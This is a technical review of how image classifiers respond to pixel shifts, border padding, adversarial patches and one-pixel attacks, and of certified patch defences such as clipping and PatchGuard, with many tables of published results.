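When Azulay and Weiss retested Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the label of about 15% of photographs embedded at an unfamiliar size. They explain the remaining failures with the example of a spike blurred by the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Subsampling keeps every second value, which leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the spike's position. Both add up to 8, as the sampling theorem requires. But if the next layer ignores values up to 5, it responds only to the second version. The thresholds that suppress background noise in Lahoti and colleagues' proofs can therefore undo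 the benefit of the blur.

Blurring also weakens fine detail. With Zhang's three-pixel blur in both directions, an isolated spike of height 1 has a height of 0.25 after subsampling if it lies on the sampling grid. If it lies between samples in both directions, it becomes four values of 0.0625. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so average pooling gives the same result. The maximum, however, varies by a factor of four, and a later threshold may remove the spike. The centre of an evenly bright patch at least three pixels wide keeps its full height.

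Zhang measured a loss of this kind in a network that generates pictures of building facades. Total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, was 7.80 in real pictures, 7.48 in the unmodified network's output and 5.84 when the network used a four-pixel blur. The classification tests give only indirect evidence. When the training data included shifted images, the strongest blur raised a VGG network's consistency on CIFAR-10 from 96.6% to 98.8% and lowered its accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%. Zhang did not break accuracy down by object size, so accuracy on objects a few pixels wide could have fallen even though overall accuracy on ImageNet rose.

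### Letting the image choose the grid

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) avoids the need for a blur by changing which positions a layer keeps. With a stride of two, there are four possible sampling grids, because the kept rows can be odd or even, and so can the kept columns. An ordinary network always uses the same grid. The paper's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, sums the squared values on each grid across all feature maps and keeps the grid with the largest sum.

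In the spike example, the odd positions are selected when the spike is at 3 and the even positions when it is at 4. The output contains the spike both times, with identical values, so a later threshold has the same effect. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, without shifts in the training data.

| Subsampling | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.39% | 64.88% |
| Five-pixel blur | 87.88% | 66.85% |
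| Adaptive grid | 100% | 67.05% |
| Adaptive grid and two-pixel blur | 100% | 67.60% |

The consistency comes from the architecture, so networks have it even before training. In two versions with wider blurs, 2 and 10 of the 50,000 images failed because two grids had exactly the same sum.

A network can be perfectly consistent under shifts and still miss a small signal every time. Suppose a feature map has a spike of height 3 at position 3 and another of height 1 at position 6. The layer keeps the odd grid, which has the larger sum of squares, and discards the smaller spike. After a one-pixel shift, it keeps the even grid and again discards the smaller spike, now at position 7. A slight blur beforehand would spread some of the smaller spike onto the grid that is kept. Chaman and Dokmanić recommend combining blurring with grid selection to improve accuracy, but they report averages over whole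 test sets, not accuracy on small signals.

### Shifts that bring new pixels into view

The 100% figure applies to the cyclic (wrap-around) shifts that Singla and colleagues used. The mathematics depends on the shifted image containing exactly the same pixels as before. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the view and a different one enters. In a 224×224 image this replaces only 0.4% of the pixels, but each layer can spread the difference further inward from the border. With ordinary zero padding and crops that shift in this way, Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive grid reached 95.12% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, compared with 95.13% for a five-pixel blur and 90.81% for the unmodified network.

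Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested realistic shifts on leading models of the time. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stayed fully visible in every crop. They checked whether a shift changed the label and whether it changed the representation, the list of numbers that a model computes before classifying. They counted the representation as changed if the shifted image had a different nearest neighbour among 1,300 pictures of the same class.

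The table gives the share of images affected by a one-pixel shift. "Worst" means at least one permitted shift caused a change, and "random" means the shift was chosen by chance. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were pretrained on very large datasets, and AFC is a convolutional network designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts.

| Model | Representation, worst | Representation, random | Label, worst | Label, random |
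|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 24.0% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 34.4% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.0% | 18.0% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 37.6% | 15.2% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| AFC | 10.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

Shifman and Weiss summarise the results for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP as about 40% and the result for AFC as 11%, which is slightly above the figure in their table. Both numbers measure changes in the representation under the worst shift. This is a demanding test because several of the 1,300 pictures of the same class may be almost equally close, and a tiny change can then reorder them. A random shift changed DINOv2's label for only 2.4% of the images. The representation matters more when other software uses it directly, for instance to search for similar pictures.

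Their remedy works with any existing classifier. A fixed formula scores every 140×140 crop of the image, and the classifier receives only the crop with the highest score. As long as the same crop wins after a shift, the classifier's input is identical. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that no shift of up to Δ pixels changes it is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

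for an image n pixels wide and crops k pixels wide. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 91%. In the experiment, DINOv2's representation withstood every one-pixel shift for 95% of the images, up from 62%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

The formula need not recognise objects, and even a random one works. This is a drawback for small signals, because a 140×140 crop covers only 39% of the image and may miss the object. ImageNet is a weak test of this case because its objects tend to be large and central.

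Most newer measurements use cyclic shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares three versions of XCiT-Nano, a small transformer, on ImageNet. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every whole-pixel shift.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% |
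| Adaptive grid | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% |

A half-pixel shift replaces every pixel with a blend of its neighbours, so the four grids no longer contain the same values and the adaptive method's guarantee no longer holds. The unmodified model dropped almost 20 points, so replacing convolution with attention does not remove the problem.

Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, return to VGG-16, whose final layers have separate weights for each position. Replacing these layers with global average pooling reduced the average relative loss under shifts of up to 50 pixels from 0.09 to 0.05 on a 160-class subset of ImageNet. The remaining sensitivity varied periodically with the size of the shift. They trace this pattern to the pooling windows, and global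 pooling at the end of the network cannot remove aliasing from earlier layers.

### Blind spots from zero padding

Subsampling can also cause problems when combined with the zeros that networks add at the image border. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) began with a traffic-light detector that found a small, clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next. The main difference between the frames was a slight vertical shift as the car moved forward.

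When an object detector was given a blank image, its feature maps contained lines that matched nothing in the input. The lines started at the border in early layers and moved inward in later ones. In a band near the top of the image, they raised the detector's score for "background" and lowered its score for "traffic light". A traffic light inside the band scored 7%, far below the level needed for a detection. Moving the scene up or down restored a high score.

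The cause is partly the stride. If a row of eight values has one zero added at each end, a filter three values wide with a stride of two covers places 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9 of the padded row. It uses the zero on the left but never reaches the one on the right, at place 10. With nine values it uses both. In ResNets, the usual input width of 224 pixels causes this imbalance at all five subsampling layers. During training, the filters therefore cover zeros at the top and left more often than at the bottom and right, which makes their weights lopsided.

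One remedy is an input width of 225, which makes the padding even at every layer. Five ImageNet classifiers retrained at this size gained 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, a small effect on photographs whose objects are mostly near the center. The other remedy is to fill the border with mirrored values instead of zeros. This made lights in the former blind spot detectable, and retraining the traffic-light detector with mirror padding improved its average precision, a score that combines missed lights and false alarms.

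| Required overlap between predicted and true box | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 50% | 49.58% | 57% |
| 75% | 3.7% | 8.44% |

The gain is largest at the middle requirement, which fits Alsallakh and colleagues' finding that the lines also displaced the predicted boxes. However, models can train and run up to 50% faster with zero padding than with the alternatives.

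Some filters specialise in detecting the image border. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for filters whose responses at an edge of the image differ clearly even from their most extreme responses elsewhere. They found 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or roughly 2% of the filters examined. A slightly looser cut-off raises the ResNet-50 count to 193.

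To measure the influence of the 81 padding-aware filters, the researchers switched only those filters from zero padding to reflected values. The average predicted probability of some classes changed by up to about 10%, much more than when they switched an equal number of other filters. Although padding-aware filters are common, switching them rarely changed the predicted label. The two versions disagreed on 67 of the 5,000 images whose output changed most.

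### Chance placement and deliberate search

A random-shift test estimates how often a small, random change in framing changes a model's answer. Shifman and Weiss found low rates of label change in photographs with a clearly visible main object. Azulay and Weiss's results suggest that the risk is considerably higher for small or unusually framed objects. A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong, for example by labeling every image "dog".

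The worst-case figures come from a very limited search. Allowing shifts of up to nine pixels in each direction gives an attacker 360 alternatives to the original image, all natural views of the same scene. Choosing the worst shift instead of a random one still raises the share of changed labels for DINOv2 from 4.1% to 15.8%. By contrast, an attacker with a square patch covering 3% of the image can choose 4,563 colour values freely and use the model's gradients to find the most damaging combination.

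Shift tests don't cover those combinations, so a high score is little evidence of how a network handles them. For example, if a patch makes a perfectly shift-invariant network label a dog as a toaster, the network will give that label under every cyclic shift of the patched image and still score 100% for consistency. There is also an argument that shift invariance can itself lower adversarial robustness.

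## Attacks with patches and single pixels

A patch attack is a numerical search for the most damaging pixel values in a small region. The search is efficient if the attacker has a copy of the network, because the gradient calculation that normally adjusts the network's weights can adjust the pixels instead.

### How an attacker computes a patch

The attacker fills the region with random colours, runs the network on the altered image, and calculates how a slight change to each pixel value would affect a label's probability. A targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and lowers the probability of the true one. As in PGD, the attacker takes many small steps, but changes only the values inside the region. With steps of 2/255, a pixel can go from black to white in 128 steps, and some attacks run for 10,000. *Localizing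 Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) applies the same restriction to three standard whole-image attacks, but adds noise to the region instead of replacing its pixels.

This procedure gives a patch for one image and one position. A universal patch has to work in pictures that the attacker has never had. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed one by choosing the patch q that maximises an average,

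E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(q, x, l, t)) ],

where ŷ is the target label and A pastes q into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the average over random choices of x, l and t. Because the background and position keep changing during the search, a pattern that works in only one setting gains little.

A universal patch must be much larger than a patch made for a single image to be reliable. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) pasted 16×16-pixel patches, each made for a single image, into other images. The patches fooled ResNet-18 in 3.4% of cases and DeiT-small, a transformer, in 2.1%.

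### Changing one pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the attacked region to a single pixel. A 32×32 colour image allows about 17 billion such changes, since each of the 1,024 pixels can take 16.8 million colours. Su and colleagues searched these changes without gradients, using only the network's class probabilities.

Their method, differential evolution, maintains 400 candidates, each with two coordinates and three colour values. In every round it combines randomly chosen candidates into 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it is more effective. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, so it tries up to about 40,000 changes. The table gives the share of images for which an untargeted attack succeeded.

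| Network | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | CIFAR-10, original | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 22.6% | not tested |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% | not tested |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% | not tested |
| AlexNet | not tested | not tested | 16.0% |

The highest success rates come from a version of the test set on the competition site Kaggle, in which some images were blurred or rotated, or contained stray pixels. That test also included images the networks already misclassified. Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images on the original test set, and the rates fell by more than half. Brown and colleagues' remark that one pixel can fool networks on most CIFAR-10 images therefore applies only to the Kaggle version. Even random one-pixel changes succeeded against the all-convolutional network on 49.7% of the Kaggle images, so many of those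 images must have been misclassified already or close to a decision boundary.

One pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, the same share as a 7×7 square in a 224×224 photograph. In the ImageNet test, one pixel was only 0.002% of the image. The 16.0% success rate in that test came from 24 successes in 150 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 23%. AlexNet's accuracy was 57%, and it gave the wrong labels an average probability of only 23%. These limits make the result weak evidence about later networks.

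The change to the pixel is large, averaging 123 to 158 levels out of 255 in each colour channel. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that networks vulnerable to ordinary attacks may not be vulnerable to one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. Changing more pixels makes the attack much stronger. Su and colleagues cite an earlier method that changed about 30 pixels, or 3% of the image, and fooled two of the same kinds of network in 98% of cases.

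### Patches for any scene and patches for one image

Brown and colleagues trained universal patches to make five ImageNet networks output the label "toaster". They tested each patch size on 400 images, with the patch at a random position. They trained some patches on all five networks and others on only four, then tested the second kind on the fifth network to find out whether an attacker needs access to the target. Both kinds were far more effective than pasting in a photograph of a real toaster. According to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023), a patch must cover about 10% of the image to fool ResNet-50 in this way, which is a square 71 pixels wide in a 224×224 photograph.

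Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits how people label training images. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network must learn which object is most prominent. A patch can produce stronger evidence for "toaster" than a real toaster does, and the network then disregards the other objects. The poor results with the toaster photograph fit this explanation. Brown and colleagues could also disguise the patch as a tie-dye pattern and keep much of its effect, so it need not look suspicious to people.

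Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, computed patches for individual images. Each step of the computation raises the score of the target class and lowers that of whichever class currently ranks first. According to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), these patches usually lie away from the main object, so they don't work by covering it. With a 42×42-pixel patch in a 299×299 image (2% of the area), the target class ranked first in 91% of 110 attempts and had a probability of at least 90% in 79% of them.

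Those rates are for patches whose values could lie outside the valid pixel range. No camera or ordinary image file can supply such values. The rates therefore show how sensitive the network is to input values in a small region, and may overstate what an attacker could achieve with a real image.

### How one region outvotes the rest

With global average pooling, a patch that affects only one position of a 7×7 feature map has to outweigh the other 48. Suppose those 48 each give the true class a score of 1 and another class a score of 0. At the remaining position, the patch gives the true class 0 and the other class s. The averages are

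true class: 48/49 = 0.98, other class: s/49.

The patch determines the predicted class when s is greater than 48. ReLU has no upper limit, and the pooling step does not prevent s from being this large.

In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that universal patches produce unusually large features. For a patch covering 5% of the image, they divided the largest change in any local feature by the average L2 norm (size) of the local features in the clean image. In ResNet-50 this ratio rose from 1.05 in an early stage to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39 in later stages, so the patch's influence accumulates with depth.

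A ratio of 3.39 is far below 48 because a real patch affects several positions. The final features of ResNet-50 are 32 pixels apart, and Yu and colleagues measured an effective receptive field with a radius of 71 pixels. A circle of that size covers about 15 positions. If c is the share of the patch's total influence that falls on the most affected position, their estimate of the smallest ratio R for a successful attack on a 7×7 map becomes

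R > 49c / √2.

The √2 allows for a patch that supports the target class and counts against the true class at the same time. R would have to be above 35 if all the influence fell on one position, but only above 0.7 if it spread evenly over the map. The measured receptive field gives a minimum R of 2.2, which 99.2% of the attacked images exceeded. The estimate assumes, among other things, that clean features point exactly towards the true class, so it isn't a proven bound for any particular network.

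This explanation depends on the patch being local, since a faint change to the whole image need not make any one feature stand out.

### Limiting the largest features

Yu and colleagues' defence shortens features that are much longer than the average. If f is a local feature, ‖f‖ its norm and m the mean norm over the feature map, the clipping layer replaces f with

f · min(1, αm / ‖f‖).

With α = 1.1, clipping shortens any feature longer than 1.1 times the mean norm to that length. If s is 49 in the example above and the scores are treated as norms, the mean norm is 1.98. Clipping then reduces the patch's score from 49 to 2.18, and the other class averages 0.04 instead of 1. A larger score can still succeed because it also raises the mean, but with one clipping layer the attacker needs a score of about 2,090 instead of 48. Yu and colleagues insert many such layers, so the effect builds up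 through the network.

The defence was tested on ImageNet with universal patches computed for the modified networks, so the patches were adapted to the clipping. The table shows results for α = 1.1.

| Network | Clean accuracy, unmodified | Clean accuracy, clipped | Accuracy under attack, unmodified | Accuracy under attack, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
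| Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

The large gains suggest that outsized features are an important part of how these patches work. The defence lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points and, in ResNet-50, adds about 5% more computation. It was less effective against patches made for a single image than against patches that had to work on every image. In ResNet-50 with α = 1.0, accuracy under attack was 50.6% for the former and 58.3% for the latter. Stretching the patch to four times its height lowered accuracy to 55.4%, because a long patch affects more of the map. The defence can also fail when the real object produces only weak features. Yu and colleagues give the example of chocolate sauce, which has little texture.

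These accuracies may also be too high. When the layer clips a feature, small changes to the feature's length have almost no effect on the output. This weakens the gradients that the attacker follows, so the search may stall and the attack fail even if a damaging patch exists.

### Convolutional networks and transformers under the same attack

A vision transformer such as DeiT cuts a 224×224 image into 196 tiles of 16×16 pixels. Gu and colleagues trained ResNets with the same procedure as DeiT to compare the architectures fairly. ResNet-50 and DeiT-small have similar numbers of parameters (25 and 22 million) and reached similar accuracy on clean images (78.8% and 79.9%).

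The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images the model first classified correctly but misclassifies after the change. Adversarial tiles can take any valid pixel values. Natural corruptions are 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at their highest strength.

| Tiles altered | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
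| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 32, natural | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96, natural | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 196, natural | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

The transformers withstand natural corruption better than the convolutional networks do, but they withstand adversarial tiles much worse. A single adversarial tile covering 0.5% of the image fools ResNet-50 more often than natural corruption of almost half the image does. Testing with natural corruption is therefore a poor substitute for testing with an attack, and here it would have ranked the two architectures in the wrong order for adversarial robustness.

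Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In each layer, a tile's new feature is a weighted sum of the features of all tiles, and the weight of tile j for tile i is

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ),

where Z is a score for how relevant one tile is to another. A damaged tile may get a low score and hence little weight. But an attacker can raise the score. DeiT has 197 entries to weigh, one for each tile and one that collects information for the label, so with equal scores each has a weight of 0.5%. Adding 10 to one score raises its weight to 99%. With average pooling, the attacker has to overcome a fixed weight of one forty-ninth by producing a large feature, whereas attention lets the attacker change the weight itself.

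The gradients support this account only in part. In DeiT-small, the pixel with the strongest effect on the true class's score lay inside the adversarial tile in 8.3% of cases, compared with 0.17% in ResNet-50. The tile is one of 196, so it would contain that pixel about 0.5% of the time by chance. The attack clearly draws influence to the tile in DeiT-small, but the strongest pixel is still usually elsewhere. Better evidence comes from Mixer, which also uses tiles but has no attention. Its fooling rate was 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's.

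Dividing all scores by a temperature T above 1 makes the resulting weights more equal. With T = 2, the tile in the example above gets a weight of 43% instead of 99%. Gu and colleagues found that the temperature made DeiT more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. An attacker who can raise the tile's score by 20 instead of 10 would restore the 99% weight, though the rest of the network may make that difficult.

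### Position and alignment

On ResNets, attacks near the centre of the image succeeded most often. ImageNet's objects also tend to be central, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test on photographs with the main object in a corner. The centre remained the most vulnerable area, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. They suggest that central pixels can affect more units than corner pixels. A patch in the very corner would strongly affect only about a quarter as many final features as one in the centre, given the effective receptive field that Yu and colleagues measured. Attacks on DeiT succeeded about equally often at all positions, even for photographs with central objects, perhaps because every tile can exchange information with every other tile.

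Adversarial patches against transformers depend instead on the grid of tiles. Gu and colleagues computed a patch for one tile and then moved it without changing it.

| Movement to one side | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels, a whole tile | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |

A patch moved exactly onto another tile gives the transformer the same 256 pixels in a different place, and the attack sometimes still works. If the patch moves by one pixel, the grid divides the pattern differently and the attack nearly always fails. The ResNet patches fail after any move, so fragility under small shifts isn't unique to transformers. An attacker who computes a patch for a single position has no reason to make it work elsewhere.

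A patch can also work across tile boundaries if the attacker computes it there. When Gu and colleagues chose the patch's position at random before computing it, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, which was still higher than ResNet-50's. Alignment with the grid therefore strengthens the attack but isn't necessary, since only about one in 220 possible positions is aligned.

Shao later computed universal patches that work against transformers at random positions. A small convolutional network turns random noise into a patch, and training changes only this network, not the attacked model. The table shows how often the attacked model gave the label Shao chose.

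| Patch width in pixels | Share of image | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

A 48-pixel patch completely covers at least four 16-pixel tiles wherever it is placed, and an 80-pixel patch covers at least 16. This helps explain why large patches can work without being aligned to the tiles.

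Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, was by far the easiest to fool. Gu and colleagues had found Swin as robust as convolutional networks, and suggested that its windows prevent a single tile from attracting attention across the whole image. The two results are compatible, because Gu and colleagues attacked one small tile in a known image, whereas Shao's smallest patch has nine times the area and must work on many images. Windows that protect against one tile may not protect against a patch that fills much of a window. Shao tested no convolutional networks, so these results don't show which architecture is more robust.

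### Scattered pixels and fainter patches

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack for transformers. It selects the tile that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then changes that tile's pixels to cause an error and attract more attention. Against ResNets, it selects the tile whose pixels have the strongest gradients. Altering one tile reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-small and 24.0% for ResNet-50, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' ranking.

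Fu and colleagues then varied how many pixels the attack altered and where it could place them. A sparse attack changes few pixels but doesn't limit how much each one changes, and the one-pixel attack is the extreme case. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 and DeiT-small scored 76.2% and 79.5% before the attack.

| Pixels altered | ResNet-50, one tile | DeiT-small, one tile | ResNet-50, anywhere | DeiT-small, anywhere |
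|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.0% | 69.0% | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| 50 | 49.0% | 59.7% | 24.2% | 51.4% |
| 151 | 30.7% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| 251 | 24.0% | 7.9% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

When the attack is confined to one tile, the transformer is more robust than ResNet-50 if few of the tile's pixels are altered and less robust if most are. When the pixels can lie anywhere, ResNet-50 does worse in every row. Its accuracy falls to almost zero when 251 altered pixels are scattered over the image, compared with 24.0% when they are all in one tile.

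Average pooling may be the reason. A single tile has to produce very large features at a few positions to change the average, while scattered pixels can push every position slightly towards the wrong class. If so, a scattered-pixel attack would produce no unusually large features, and clipping would do little to stop it. Yu and colleagues claim protection only against attacks on a concentrated region.

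Limiting the strength of the change affects the ranking similarly. When the attack could change each value in one tile by at most 8/255, DeiT-small kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. The transformer still led at 32/255, by 45.8% to 35.2%, but trailed at 128/255, by 14.5% to 24.6%. Weak or scattered changes resemble the faint whole-image attacks under which transformers also tended to do better. A strong, dense change to one tile gives the attacker much more control over the transformer's attention.

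### How training affects the ranking

Gu and colleagues also tested faint patches and found ResNet-50 more robust than DeiT-small, while Fu and colleagues found the reverse. With a perturbation limit of about 8/255, one tile fooled ResNet-50 in 2.9% of cases and DeiT-small in 4.1% in Gu and colleagues' test. In Fu and colleagues' test, attacks with the same limit made ResNet-50 get about 33% of its initially correct answers wrong, and DeiT-small about 16%.

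The second pair of figures is so much higher partly because the attacks differed. Fu and colleagues attacked the most promising tile in each image. Gu and colleagues' main test used 19,600 attacked images, which is consistent with attacking 100 photographs at each of 196 positions. That would average over strong and weak positions. The reversed order may instead come from training. Fu and colleagues used the standard published ResNet-50, whereas Gu and colleagues trained theirs with DeiT's procedure. Attacking both versions with the same method would test this.

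Other results confirm that training and design details matter. Gu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different ways of rescaling weights and features. A version with rescaled weights had a fooling rate of 51.3% under a patch attack. Adding group normalisation, which rescales groups of features, raised the rate to 71.1%, although clean accuracy was almost the same (93.6% and 93.8%). This gap of almost 20 points is larger than the 9-point gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 under one adversarial tile.

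Adversarial training can narrow the gap between architectures. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 against faint whole-image changes of up to 4/255 and then attacked them with unrestricted tiles.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | One tile | Two tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny, ordinary | 72.0% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 71.8% | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-tiny, adversarial | 66.4% | 22.5% | 6.3% |
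| ResNet-18, adversarial | 60.1% | 23.5% | 11.6% |

The difference shrinks from almost 9 points to 1 with one tile, but ResNet-18 is still clearly ahead with two. Training against faint changes gives some protection against patches, but most images remain vulnerable. None of these comparisons includes ConvNeXt, and its design and training differ from those of the ResNets, so its place in the ranking is uncertain.

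The accuracies are also only upper limits on what the models would achieve against the best possible attack. In Fu and colleagues' results with 25 altered pixels, ResNet-50 kept 38.5% accuracy when the attack could use 32 tiles, but 49.2% when it could use all 196. An attack that can use all 196 tiles can make every change available in the 32, so the best such attack must be at least as strong. The search therefore missed stronger attacks, and ResNet-50's accuracy against the best 196-tile attack is at most 38.5%.

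## Certified defences that limit what each feature sees

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that the defended model will label a particular image correctly under any patch the threat model allows, at any position and with any colours, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof.

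*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a certified accuracy of 61.6% against any square patch covering 2% of the image, which means that no attack with such a patch can push accuracy on the test images below 61.6%. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that an attack reduced the accuracy of one uncertified defence on ImageNet to 14%, while the paper's own defence had a certified accuracy of 13.9% for the same patch size. A stronger attack could lower the first figure but not the second.

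The proof doesn't cover a larger patch or a second one if the threat model excludes them. Checking whether the guarantee holds for an image also requires the clean image and its true label, which a camera in use doesn't supply. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the guarantee holds for new images, assuming they resemble the test set.

### How many features a patch can reach

Suppose a patch is p pixels wide, each local feature has a receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart. In one dimension, a patch that starts at pixel i ends at pixel i + p − 1. A field overlaps it only if the field starts somewhere from i − r + 1 to i + p − 1, which is a range of p + r − 1 pixels. Since a field starts only at every s-th pixel, the number of features per side that the patch can reach is at most

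⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

For p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, this is 48/8 = 6, so the patch affects at most 6 × 6 = 36 features. A network with these values of r and s has 26 × 26 = 676 final features for a 224×224 photograph, so at least 640 of them (about 95%) are identical to those in the clean image.

For ResNet-50, with r = 483 and s = 32, the formula gives 17 features per side. The final map has only seven per side, so a single patch can reach all 49 features and a proof can't rely on any of them.

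An adversarial patch can reach a feature without reversing its prediction. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The share of wrong local predictions rose from 15.3% to 56.4%, but the final label was wrong for 99.1% of images because a few very large scores outweighed the local predictions that were still correct. A certified defence therefore has to limit both how many features a patch can reach and how much those features can contribute to the final label.

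### BagNet and robust masking

Brendel and Bethge introduced BagNet in 2019 because they wanted a network whose decisions people could trace to small regions of the image. It is the type of modified ResNet-50 that Pawlowski and colleagues used for needle MNIST. Its 1×1 filters combine only the values at a single position, so they don't enlarge the receptive field, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. BagNet alone has no certified robustness because it still averages its local scores.

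PatchGuard, the defence that Xiang and colleagues built on BagNet, replaces the average with a procedure called robust masking:

1. Each local feature gives a score for every class, called the local class evidence. PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, since an attacker could otherwise subtract an unlimited amount from the true class.
2. For each class separately, PatchGuard slides a window over the map and finds the position with the most evidence. The window is as large as the area a patch can reach, which is 6×6 features in the example above.
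3. It removes the evidence in that window and adds up the rest.
4. The class with the largest remaining total becomes the label.

In a one-dimensional example with eight features, a patch can affect two neighbouring ones. The attacker replaces the evidence for "dog" at positions 3 and 4 with strong evidence for "cat".

| Class and image | Evidence at positions 1 to 8 | Total | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
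| Dog, clean | 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Cat, clean | 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Dog, attacked | 2 2 0 0 2 2 2 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Cat, attacked | 0 1 50 50 1 0 1 0 | 103 | 3 |

The totals favour "cat" by 103 to 12, but after removal "dog" wins by 8 to 3.

The proof covers every other choice the attacker could make. Let t be the evidence for "cat" outside the patch's reach and e the evidence the attacker creates inside it. PatchGuard removes the window with the most evidence, e′, which is at least e because the attacked window is one of the candidates. The remaining evidence, t + e − e′, therefore can't exceed t, whether the attacker uses large values or values so small that PatchGuard removes a different window.

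The attacker lowers the true class's score most by erasing all the evidence within reach. PatchGuard then removes the strongest remaining window, which gives the lowest possible final score. Adding some evidence back could never lower this score, because it would raise the total by at least as much as it raised the strongest window. For every patch position, the certification program compares this lowest score with the highest possible score for each wrong class. In the example, "dog" never falls below 8 and "cat" never exceeds 3, so the image is certified.

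### The cost for small objects

Robust masking also removes a window when there is no attack. If the evidence for "dog" in a clean image were 0 0 8 8 0 0 0 0, masking would reduce the total from 16 to 0, and "cat" would win with 2. A small object is likely to produce such concentrated evidence, and PatchGuard can't tell from the map alone whether an object or a patch produced it.

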